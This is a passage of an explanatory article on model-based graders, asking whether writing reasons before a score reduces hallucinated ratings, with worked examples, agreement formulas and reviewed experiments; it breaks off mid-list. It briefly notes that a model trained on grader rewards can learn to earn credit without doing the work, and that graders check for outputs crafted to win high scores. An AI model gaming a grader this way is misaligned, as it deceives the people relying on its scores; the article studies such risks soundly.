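# Rationale before score in model-based graders: does reasoning from stated criteria reduce hallucinated ratings?

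## What is a rationale-before-score grader, and what is a hallucinated rating?

A model-based grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a text and rates it. Some graders return only a score, while others also give a rationale, meaning written reasons for the score. A rationale-before-score grader writes the rationale first. Developers like this order because a grader that has to cite evidence from the text should be less likely to give marks for things the text doesn't contain. Testing whether this happens requires a fairly exact definition of such unsupported marks.

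### What the grader reads and returns

Everything the grader knows about a case arrives in one packet of text. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested graders on 224 real high-school mathematics answers, and they write the task as

$$(\hat{y}, E) = M(P, R, S)$$

Here the model $M$ takes a problem $P$, a reference solution with a step-by-step rubric $R$, and a student's response $S$. It returns a score $\hat{y}$ and a rationale $E$. A rubric is a set of scoring criteria, usually with a description of each level. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for building graders, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion independently. A criterion can be a yes-or-no test, an ordered scale or a choice among unordered categories.

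Many graders get less than this. The packet may hold no reference answer, or no rubric beyond a request to rate the quality. An ordinary grader can't look for what is missing. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of graders that run their own checks, starts from this limit. An ordinary grader can guess, or it can decline to answer if its designer allows that. Autorubric has a "cannot assess" verdict for this purpose.

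*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) distinguishes pointwise grading, in which the model scores one text at a time, from pairwise grading, in which it reads two and decides which is better. A pairwise choice avoids the question of what a 7 means, but it doesn't show whether either text is good. A pointwise score is easier to analyze because a reader can ask what each point was given for.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, use model-based graders when a program can't check the answer. Schools and testing researchers also try them on essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Developers also use the scores as rewards in training. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with a small model, using reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. Grading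 errors matter more in training, because if a grader gives credit for work that isn't there, the model can learn to get the credit without doing the work.

### One answer, four instructions

Suppose a biology test includes a three-point question, "Why do leaves look green?" The rubric gives one point for naming chlorophyll, one for saying that it absorbs red and blue light, and one for saying that leaves reflect green light. A student writes, "Leaves contain chlorophyll, which soaks up sunlight. The green light bounces off, so that is what we see." On a plain reading, this answer earns two points, because the student never says which colours the chlorophyll absorbs.

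Suppose the grader gets the same question, rubric and answer each time, and only the closing instruction changes.

| Instruction | Wording of the prompt | A plausible output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | "Score the answer from 0 to 3 using the rubric. Reply with the number only." | "3" |
| Score-before-rationale | "Score the answer from 0 to 3 using the rubric. Give the number first, then explain it." | "3. The answer names chlorophyll, says that it absorbs red and blue light, and explains that leaves reflect green light." |
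| Unconstrained reasoning, then score | "Think step by step about the answer, then score it from 0 to 3 using the rubric." | "The student has the right idea and puts it clearly. A complete answer would mention photosynthesis and this one doesn't, so it falls short of full marks. Score: 2." |
| Criterion-bound rationale, then score | "Take the criteria one at a time. For each, quote the words that meet it, or write 'none'. Give the point only where there is a quotation. Then add up the points." | "Chlorophyll: 'Leaves contain chlorophyll', 1. Absorbs red and blue: none, 0. Reflects green: 'The green light bounces off', 1. Score: 2." |

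These outputs are invented to show some ways a grader can go wrong, and a good current model might well give a 2 under all four instructions. But the order of the score and the reasons doesn't depend on the model's quality. A language model writes from left to right, so in score-before-rationale it has already written the 3 when it begins the explanation, and the explanation cannot change the score. In the last two rows, the score comes after the reasons and can depend on them.

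Prompts in actual use are messier. A direct-scoring prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists rules, including a check for outputs crafted to win a high score, but allows only an integer from 0 to 9 as the answer. The template in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) requires credit per criterion and evidence from the response, and it forbids the grader to infer reasoning that isn't present. But the final score is the first of its seven items, so a model that fills them in order scores before it looks for evidence. A stricter German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) instructs the grader to keep observable evidence separate from the decision drawn from it, to add no implicit statements, and to apply each criterion only by its own definition.

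It's also easy to change several things at once. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) contrasts a vague pairwise prompt, which asks only for "A" or "B", with a recommended one that names four criteria and requests a short justification for each before the scores. If the second prompt does better, the credit could belong to the criteria, to the justifications or to their position, and only experiments that vary the rubric by itself can tell. (Even the recommended template has a field called "reasoning" that comes after the winner.)

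### Three forms of hallucinated rating

People say that a language model hallucinates when it produces fluent output that has no basis. A hallucinated rating is a score based on something that isn't in the graded text, its source or the rubric. The source is the material the text is supposed to reflect, such as the article behind a summary. Whether a rating is hallucinated depends on its basis, not on whether the score is correct.

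One form of hallucinated rating is invented content, where the grader credits or penalises something that isn't in the text. In a triangle problem from Mao and colleagues, a student cited the law of cosines and then wrote down three equal sides with no algebra in between. Gemini 3 Pro gave 14 out of 14, remarking that the student hadn't written the steps but that mentioning the law implied them. The expert, who also found other required justifications missing, gave 9. Because Gemini's remark noted the missing steps, this is closer to a generous reading than to fabrication, but the score still gives credit for algebra that isn't in the answer.

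*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a simpler case, which an ordinary text search could check. A grader from OpenAI had to check whether a response contained any word from a list of banned words. In some verdicts it reported banned words that appeared nowhere in the response, and in others it flagged words that did appear but weren't on the list. An audit of 18 verdicts found one of these two errors in 16, but all 18 came from cases of disagreement, so this proportion doesn't estimate the overall error rate. The errors occurred with a list of more than 20 words close in topic to the responses, and were rare with lists of 8 and 11 words.

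Invented content matters just as much when the grader is scoring a record of actions. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks with tools, identified 143 positive scores that the execution record did not support, often because the grader had mistaken a plausible account of the work for the work itself. A second model audited only the positive scores flagged by certain rules, so the figure leaves out credit wrongly withheld. Such cases also occur, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists fabricated flaws among the known failures.

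A second form is the invented criterion, where the grader reads the text correctly but holds it to a standard that isn't in the rubric. The flagged words that weren't on the banned list are an example. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test of 2,458 cases, each pairing a model's output with a single yes-or-no criterion and a human label. They found that even the best graders repeatedly made an error they call requirement expansion, where the grader demands specific wording or unrequested reasoning. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding tasks, treating optional conditions as mandatory.

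An invented criterion can also raise a score. In Mao and colleagues' data, another student made an algebra slip in the second line of a trigonometry problem. Gemini identified the slip but still awarded marks for the later parts under "error carried forward", a convention that gives credit for correct work based on an earlier wrong result. Many teachers use this convention, but it wasn't in the rubric, which treated the slip as invalidating the later proof. Gemini gave the student 11 out of 14, and the expert gave 2.

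The remaining form is the unsupported score, a number that does not follow from the reasons given with it. For example, *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o marked a criminal-law essay item by item and gave a total of 4.60, although its item scores added up to 4.80. In the leaf example, the criterion-bound output would contain an unsupported score if it listed 1, 0 and 1 but gave a final score of 3.

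Some cases are harder to classify. On a sequence problem, Gemini correctly noted that the student had checked only the first few terms and had got the final sum wrong. It deducted one point for the missing proof and three for the second part, which left 10 out of 14. The expert gave 5. The grader's facts and addition were correct, but it deducted too few points for the faults it had found. If the rubric fixes the deduction for each fault, the score is unsupported because 10 does not follow from the reasons. If the rubric leaves the deductions open, the grader was merely lenient. Mao and colleagues take the stricter view and describe the failure as more one of scoring policy than of error detection.

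*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) applies an older classification to feedback on student work, dividing errors into those that conflict with the input, with the rest of the output, or with facts about the world. Of the forms described above, invented content and invented criteria both conflict with the input, while an unsupported score conflicts with the rest of the output. A factual error about the subject, such as the claim that chlorophyll absorbs green light, is a separate problem, but it leads to a hallucinated rating if the grader marks students down for not making the same claim.

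The forms also differ in how easy they are to catch. Code can check whether a quotation occurs in the answer and whether the points add up, and *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, proposes a grader that does both. If a quotation fails the check, the grader treats it as a system error and deducts no marks from the candidate. Catching an invented criterion usually takes a person who can check it against the rubric. The value of a reassuring spot-check therefore depends on what it covered. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) reports that a manual sample of a recent model's feedback in software engineering courses contained no factual errors, and suggests that hallucination may no longer be serious for such tasks. That is decent evidence against invented content in that setting, but much weaker evidence about whether the scores followed from the feedback.

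### What does not count

Two competent markers can faithfully apply the same rubric to the same answer and still give different scores. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 Thai bar-exam answers to three trained examiners and 26 models. Where the official regulation settled how to mark an answer, the examiners' and models' scores were close. On one question, the regulation did not cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. All three had read the answers properly and none had made up a rule, but they filled the gap differently. Most of the models scored in or near the majority's range, and none matched the third examiner's reading. If a model gives a 7 where the strict examiner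 gives a 2, we can say only that it disagrees with that examiner.

But legitimate disagreement can't explain most of the large gaps between model and expert scores. When a second evaluator re-marked 50 of the mathematics answers from Mao and colleagues, the two people gave the same score on 82% and never differed by two points or more, so the rubric leaves little room for interpretation. The best of the four models missed the expert score by at least two points on 26% of the answers.

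Scores also vary from run to run, because language models usually pick each word with some randomness. Human scores vary too. In a corpus of graduate essays described in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), one assessor accidentally marked the same essay twice, four days apart, and differed by a point on four of nine criteria. Repeating the grading averages out this noise. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over three to five runs captured most of the available gain, and that further votes could not fix errors a grader makes consistently. Repetition alone doesn't identify a hallucinated rating, however. A grader may invent a quotation in one run out of five or in all five, and either way someone has to check the text for it.

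### Measuring agreement

In most experiments on graders, researchers don't inspect individual ratings this way. They compare the grader's scores with human scores and report a coefficient. Four coefficients are common.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For human scores $x_i$ and grader scores $y_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

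Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two raters order the texts. Both correlations equal 1 for a perfect positive association and are close to 0 when there is none.

If a human scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, even though none of the grader's scores match the human's.

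Quadratic weighted kappa does register the shift. It charges each disagreement by its squared size and compares the total with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of texts with human score $i$ and grader score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater gave each score as often as before but the two scored independently. In the example, the two scores always differ by one point, so the observed average squared difference is 1. Pairing each of the human's four scores with each of the grader's four gives an average squared difference of 56/16, or 3.5. Kappa is therefore $1 - 1/3.5$, about 0.71.

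The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, comes at the problem from the variance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the version for absolute agreement of a single rater:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{text}}}{V_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

The three terms are estimated variances. $V_{\text{text}}$ comes from differences between the texts, $V_{\text{rater}}$ from some raters being more generous than others, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ from the remaining variation. For the four essays they are 1.67, 0.5 and 0, which gives an ICC of about 0.77. A constant offset between raters lowers the ICC, as it does kappa.

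Real graders show a similar pattern. On Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1000, Sunkavalli's 12 graders looked much alike by Pearson correlation with the human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on average, the most lenient grader scored 30 points above the human reference and the most severe scored 189 points below it.

One measure can even improve while another worsens. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, asked models to predict how students would rate feedback. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the students' personality traits reduced its mean error from 0.456 to 0.382, but the Spearman correlation also fell, from 0.532 to 0.098. ICC also depends on how much the texts differ from one another. Li and colleagues found almost the same average distance between human and model scores on a sentence-similarity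 test and a summarisation test, about a tenth of the scale on both, but the ICCs were 0.905 and 0.582 respectively.

### Why better agreement is not fewer hallucinated ratings

All four coefficients are calculated from two columns of numbers, without using the text, the rubric or the rationale. In the leaf example, the unconstrained grader reached the correct score of 2 by penalising the student for leaving out photosynthesis, which the rubric never mentions. Every agreement measure would count that as a success. The same is true when errors cancel out, such as when a grader adds a point for a sentence that isn't in the answer and deducts one for breaking a rule that isn't in the rubric.

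Agreement can also rise without any change in how the grader works. In the four-essay example, subtracting one from each of the grader's scores raises kappa from 0.71 to 1, but doesn't change what the grader read or why it scored as it did. Sunkavalli did this with real data, using 100 human-scored essays to correct each grader's average offset. This cut the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, but didn't remove anything the graders had imagined in the essays. Li and colleagues raised the ICC between human and model panels from 0.805 to 0.853 by moving from a 0–10 scale to a 0–5 scale.

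A falling coefficient doesn't prove the opposite either. If human markers tend to fill in a student's missing steps out of kindness, a grader that stops doing so will agree with them less. A low correlation may also reflect disagreement about the rubric, as with the Thai examiners.

So to show that a method reduces hallucinated ratings, an experiment has to count them by checking scores and reasons against the text and the rubric. A direct-scoring grader leaves no reasons to check. Its 3 for the leaf answer may rest on the same imagined remark about red and blue light that the score-before-rationale grader wrote down, but an auditor who reads only rationales will find the hallucination only where it was written down. Counting visible hallucinations therefore favours the grader that gives no reasons. A fair comparison needs a test that works on the scores themselves, such as deleting a sentence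 that earns a point and checking whether the score drops by that point.

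## How can writing reasons first change a score?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and adds one of them. A direct-scoring grader generates its score from the prompt alone, while a rationale-before-score grader generates it from the prompt and the reasons it has just written, which can raise or lower the probability of each possible score.

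Earlier scores may have a similar effect when a grader returns several sub-scores in one reply, as many essay graders do. In Sunkavalli's audit, sub-scores from a single call rose and fell together more than a statistical model of the essays and graders predicted. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved this leftover correlation across the six cheaper graders, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls also change the prompt, so the earlier scores may not be the only cause.

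### The score as an average over rationales

Let $x$ be the graded text, $c$ the criteria, $r$ a rationale and $s$ the score. Across all the rationales a grader might write, the probability of a given score is

$$p(s \mid x, c) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, c)\; p(s \mid x, c, r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the grader writes rationale $r$, and the second is the probability that it then gives score $s$.

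The biology answer about green leaves earns 2 points out of 3 because the student never says which colours chlorophyll absorbs. Suppose the grader identifies this omission in 80% of runs, and in those runs gives a 2 with probability 0.95 and a 3 with probability 0.05. In the other 20%, it wrongly writes that the student mentioned red and blue light, and the two probabilities swap. The overall probability of a 3 is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.23$.

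Most users run the grader once. It writes one rationale $r^*$ and draws the score from $p(s \mid x, c, r^*)$, so the sum reduces to a single term. In the leaf example, the user gets a 2 or a 3 that looks 95% certain and never sees the 77-to-23 split.

Direct scoring doesn't calculate the sum either. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the same factorisation for models that reason before answering, and notes that the averaged probability differs from the one the model assigns without reasoning. A grader could well give the leaf answer a 3 when asked for only a number and a 2 after nearly every rationale it might write.

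It's less obvious why the extra step should improve the score. The grader writes $r$ from $x$ and $c$, so the rationale can't add evidence about the student's answer beyond what's in the prompt, but it can contain working. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) explains that an intermediate step is useful when modeling the answer directly is harder than separately modeling the step and the answer given that step. Checking three criteria and adding up the points seems to be such a case, since a direct scorer has to do all of it before writing a digit. Deciding whether a poem is moving may not split into easier steps, in which case writing reasons first might add little and could introduce errors.

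### Is the rationale a regulariser?

It's tempting to describe the rationale as a regulariser, something that stops the score from wandering. In statistics, a regulariser is an extra term that discourages a model from following its training data too closely. Ridge regression, for example, chooses coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \hat{y}_i(\beta)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

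The first sum measures how far the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ are from the data $y_i$, and the second penalizes large coefficients. The analyst chooses the penalty's weight $\lambda$, often by checking predictions on data not used for fitting. The penalty makes the model fit its training data slightly less well, but the model often predicts new data better because it fits less of the noise.

A rationale narrows the range of scores a grader can justify, and in this respect the analogy holds. At first, the grader could give the leaf answer any score from 0 to 3. Once it has written "Absorbs red and blue: none, 0", a 3 would contradict its rationale. If the grader favors fluent prose, for example, that bias now has less room to change the score.

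Beyond that, the analogy with regularisation fails. Prompting a grader for reasons doesn't change the model's weights, and nothing penalises a grader that writes "none, 0" and then awards full marks. A ridge penalty also always pulls coefficients towards zero, whereas a rationale pulls the score towards whatever it contains, including mistakes. So the usual statistical reasons for expecting a regularised model to do better on new cases don't apply here.

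Some systems do fit the explanations. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, trained one small model to write explanations and another to predict human ratings from them. They argue that an explanation helps only if it carries information about the rating that the predicting model doesn't already have, and they get that information from a larger teacher model. They then reward the explainer with

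$$\log p(\text{human rating} \mid \text{text}, \text{explanation})$$

so an explanation earns more when it makes the human's rating more probable. But this reward contains no check that the explanation is true. A false remark that points to the right number earns as much as a true one that points there equally strongly.

If writing reasons first helps by narrowing the range of possible scores, the narrowing has two requirements. Let $D(r)$ be the set of scores the rubric would allow if everything in rationale $r$ were true. First, $r$ has to be true of the graded text, because otherwise $D(r)$ is the right range for some other answer that the student didn't write. We call this requirement the grounding link. Second, the score has to follow from what $r$ contains, because otherwise the grader ignored the narrowed range and picked the score some other way. We call this requirement the decision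 link.

Either link can fail while the other holds. A grader that invents a remark about red and blue light and then awards 3 points for it has a sound decision link but a broken grounding link. A grader that correctly lists 1, 0 and 1 but awards 3 instead of 2 has the opposite problem. Vague reasons also break the decision link, but less visibly. "The answer is clear and mostly complete" may be true, but it fits a 2 about as well as a 3, so something other than the rationale must have determined the score.

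The two links correspond to the two factors in the sum. The grounding link requires $p(r \mid x, c)$ to favour true rationales. The decision link concerns $p(s \mid x, c, r)$, where the graded text $x$ still appears. The grader can therefore return to the text, or to a name at the top of the page, and pass over its own reasons. A strict version of the decision link would require

$$p(s \mid x, c, r) = p(s \mid c, r)$$

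meaning that someone who had only the rubric and the reasons could predict the score as well as someone who had also read the answer. A rationale would have to be very complete to meet that standard.

A grader can invent a criterion and still give a true reason and a score that follows from it. For example, it might deduct a point because the student didn't mention photosynthesis, which is true, even though the rubric never asked for it. A grader therefore also has to take its criteria from the rubric, and asking for reasons doesn't by itself ensure that.

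### Certain in one run, different in the next

The leaf example also shows why a confident score can be a fragile one. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid r]\big)$$

with $x$ and $c$ fixed throughout. The first term is the average spread of scores after a given rationale. The second is how much the expected score moves from one rationale to another.

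In the example, the score variance after either rationale is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The expected scores are 2.05 after the accurate rationale and 2.95 after the false one, so the variance between rationales is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.130$. The total variance is about 0.177, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the difference between rationales. The score probabilities from a single run leave out that larger part.

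Real graders seem to behave this way. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) worked with models that produce a long internal reasoning trace before comparing two texts. They note that the verdict probabilities are sharply peaked once the trace exists, so they sample several traces instead of relying on the probabilities from one.

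The variation between runs can be large. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, the most self-consistent of its graders on one set of chatbot conversations, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, was less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two smaller OpenAI models reversed their choice of the better of two responses. The flip rate over 29 tasks averaged about 14% for each model, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Most verdicts were fairly stable, but a minority were close to arbitrary, and the flip rate reached 56% on one reasoning task.

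### Reading the whole distribution

How much this matters depends partly on how the user reads the score. Suppose a grader rates two answers on a five-point scale, and we can see the probability it assigns to each score.

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Likeliest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 4 | 3.7 |

The most likely score, the mode, is 4 for both answers, so using only the mode produces a tie. The mean separates them, at $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.3$ for answer A and $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 3 = 3.7$ for answer B. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes more generally that taking the mode maps different distributions to the same number and discards all information about their shape. The mean keeps some of that information but not all of it, since a 4 with complete certainty and an even split between 3 and 5 both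 have a mean of 4.

Suppose the grader now writes a rationale for each answer before scoring it. For answer A, perhaps 70% of the possible rationales lead almost surely to a 4 and 30% to a 5. Once the grader has written one of them, it gives a single score a probability close to 1. Taking the probability-weighted mean score no longer helps much, because the preference for A over B now shows up only across different rationales. Averaging over many rationales would recover it, but a single run usually gives both answers a 4.

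### What happened when graders skipped the reasons

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on four graders from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and three much smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B). Prometheus's developers had trained it for grading. Each grader judged with and without first writing a brief explanation. The explanations were generated by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so there was one explanation per case.

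The researchers used two collections of response pairs in which the preferred response was known. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning). From MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, they kept the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. A grader scored 1 for identifying the preferred response, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for choosing the other.

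They also compared three forms of judgment. In pointwise scoring, the grader rated one response at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it rated two responses in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking, it said only which was better. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, because graders often favour a response for its position.

The mean of the grader's score distribution beat the mode, its likeliest score, in 92 of 120 comparisons, mostly because the mode often produces ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately and without reasons, the modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean chose the preferred response in 72% of those ties. For Llama, the modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was right in 69% of those. The mode gets only half credit for each tie, so the mean's accuracy on tied pairs accounts for nearly all of its lead with both models. On a 99-point scale,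 the modes still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs, respectively.

Writing reasons first narrowed the score distributions in every setting measured. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation in pointwise scoring fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. For Llama, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

Direct scoring did better in 30 of 40 comparisons when the researchers used pointwise or pairwise scoring and took the mean. The table shows some of the results, as percent accuracy on all of RewardBench. Each cell gives the result with reasons first, then the result without them.

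| Grader | Pointwise scoring, mode | Pointwise scoring, mean | Pairwise ranking, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 | 69.7 / 48.8 |

In pointwise scoring, dropping the reasons improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the score was the mean of the model's probability distribution over scores, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode, the single likeliest score. With the mode, GPT-4o did slightly better when it wrote reasons. Whether reasons hurt therefore depends a good deal on whether the score is calculated from the full distribution, which reasons narrow. Most graders in practice return a number as text, which is closer to using the mode.

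The small models also account for much of the count of 30 out of 40. The five test sets were the four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench. With GPT-4o in pointwise scoring, direct scoring did better on two of them and worse on the other three. With Llama, it did better on all five. The largest gain was in the reasoning category, where direct scoring raised accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9%. This is surprising, because writing out the steps ought to help with reasoning problems.

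Wang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the narrowing of the score distribution, because the grader commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. But GPT-4o lost far less accuracy than Llama even though its distributions narrowed more. Poor rationales could explain the difference. If a small model often misreads a response while explaining it, its score after a single greedy rationale will reflect the misreading, and the narrow distribution is a symptom. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it compares direct scoring with scoring after one rationale, and never averages over several.

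The results reverse for small models in pairwise ranking. All three did better with reasons on both datasets, and without them Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance. The researchers suggest that comparing two responses at once is hard for a small model, so reasoning helps more than the loss of distributional detail hurts. Pairwise scoring seems to provide some of the same help, perhaps because writing a score for each response is already an intermediate step. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench in that format without reasons. In pairwise ranking, GPT-4o did slightly better with reasons on MT-Bench but worse on RewardBench.

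Other evidence favours asking for reasons, including early experiments in which ChatGPT had to explain its ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation generally made verdicts less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, the weaker Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. These graders returned verdicts as text, so there was no score distribution that the reasons could distort. The results concern consistency rather than accuracy, but they fit the pairwise rankings above, where reasons helped weak models most.

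The study by Wang and colleagues used one prompt per setting, and its explanations were brief. It is good evidence that writing a short rationale can make a grader lose useful information, but weaker evidence about long or carefully structured rationales. The prompts that asked for reasons always put them before the judgment, so separate experiments on order are needed to show whether their position matters.

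### Averaging and its costs

The remedy that needs the least computation is to average over the score probabilities. The user reads the probability of each score token and calculates the weighted mean, which takes one call and no extra text but requires a provider that reveals the probabilities. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) confirm in *JudgeMoE* that averaging usually beats taking the most likely score, but they also find that the best score range depends on the combination of grader and dataset.

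After a rationale, averaging the probabilities removes only the spread within that rationale. In the leaf example, it would cut the variance of the reported score from 0.177 to 0.130. To reduce the rest, the grader has to write several rationales:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{k}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score after the $j$-th independently sampled rationale. With eight rationales, the variance in the example falls to about 0.022.

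In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested graders that wrote a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning for the main tests. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, each with one correct response among four. When GPT-5.4 scored each response once, it gave the correct response the highest score in 71.7% of examples. Averaging eight scores per response raised this to 81.5%.

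Ties counted as errors, so much of the gain probably came from breaking them. The tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Lail and Markham describe the effect as noise control rather than new judgment. They didn't test a grader without explanations, so the result shows that repeated sampling helped, but not whether the explanations did.

Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once and for each explanation separately. The first three samples gave about 70% of the gain, so a user on a budget can stop early. A cheaper model may be a better buy, since eight samples from Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 sample. Eight samples also improved GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 77.1% at a sampling temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, because its outputs still varied.

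The result also depends on how the samples are combined. A majority vote treats a 5-to-4 split and a 9-to-0 split as the same verdict. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead fitted a small statistical model to the counts of wins, losses and ties, using a set of examples with known answers. Their error measure counted 1 for confusing a tie with a preference and 2 for choosing the wrong side. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 samples had an average error of 0.451 under their method and 0.647 under a majority vote. The majority vote had a lower error with four samples, 0.615, and it also did better with four samples than with 12 on the other five RewardBench 2 tasks. More votes bring the result closer to the model's most frequent verdict, which can be the wrong one. Only the fitted method used examples with known answers, so part of its lead may come from correcting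 how the model handles ties.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a formula for these diminishing returns. If $K$ reasoning paths tend to be right or wrong on the same problems, with a pairwise correlation of $c$, they are worth only

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)c}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, three paths are worth 1.9 votes, eight are worth 2.6, and no number of paths is worth more than $1/c$, or 3.3. The formula describes reasoning problems in general, so it's only a rough guide for graders. The same work finds that varying the prompt template makes the paths less correlated, which suggests rewording the instruction between samples instead of repeating it.

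Averaging still can't fix an error that the grader makes in most runs. Sunkavalli's essay graders gave stable scores after one or two calls. Random variation between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in severity between graders. Suppose the invented remark about red and blue light appeared in 80% of rationales for the leaf answer instead of 20%. The average would then settle at 2.77, and a hundred more runs wouldn't bring it down to 2.

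## Do written reasons bring scores closer to human ratings than a bare score?

The simplest test asks one grader to score the same texts twice, first with a bare score and then with written reasons, and checks which scores are closer to human ratings. The two best-known experiments of this kind, both from 2023, used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and had conflicting results.

### G-Eval wrote steps, not reasons

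*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes its grader as using chain of thought, the usual name for step-by-step reasoning. The label is a little misleading, because the grader writes no rationale for its scores. The model first reads the task and the criteria and writes a short list of evaluation steps, along the lines of "read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score from 1 to 5". The same steps then go into the prompt for every summary, so they contain nothing about the one being graded, and the grader fills in a form marked "scores ONLY".

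The steps only slightly increased agreement with human ratings. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles with human ratings, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them.

### Four ways to ask ChatGPT for a rating

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, took G-Eval's design apart using a cheaper grader, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. They used SummEval, where the human ratings cover coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and Topical-Chat, which has 360 replies in 60 conversations. They kept the task description and the criteria fixed and changed only the closing instruction:

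- *Score only* is G-Eval's form, which allows nothing but a number.
- *Free text* asks a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5, and doesn't restrict the reply.
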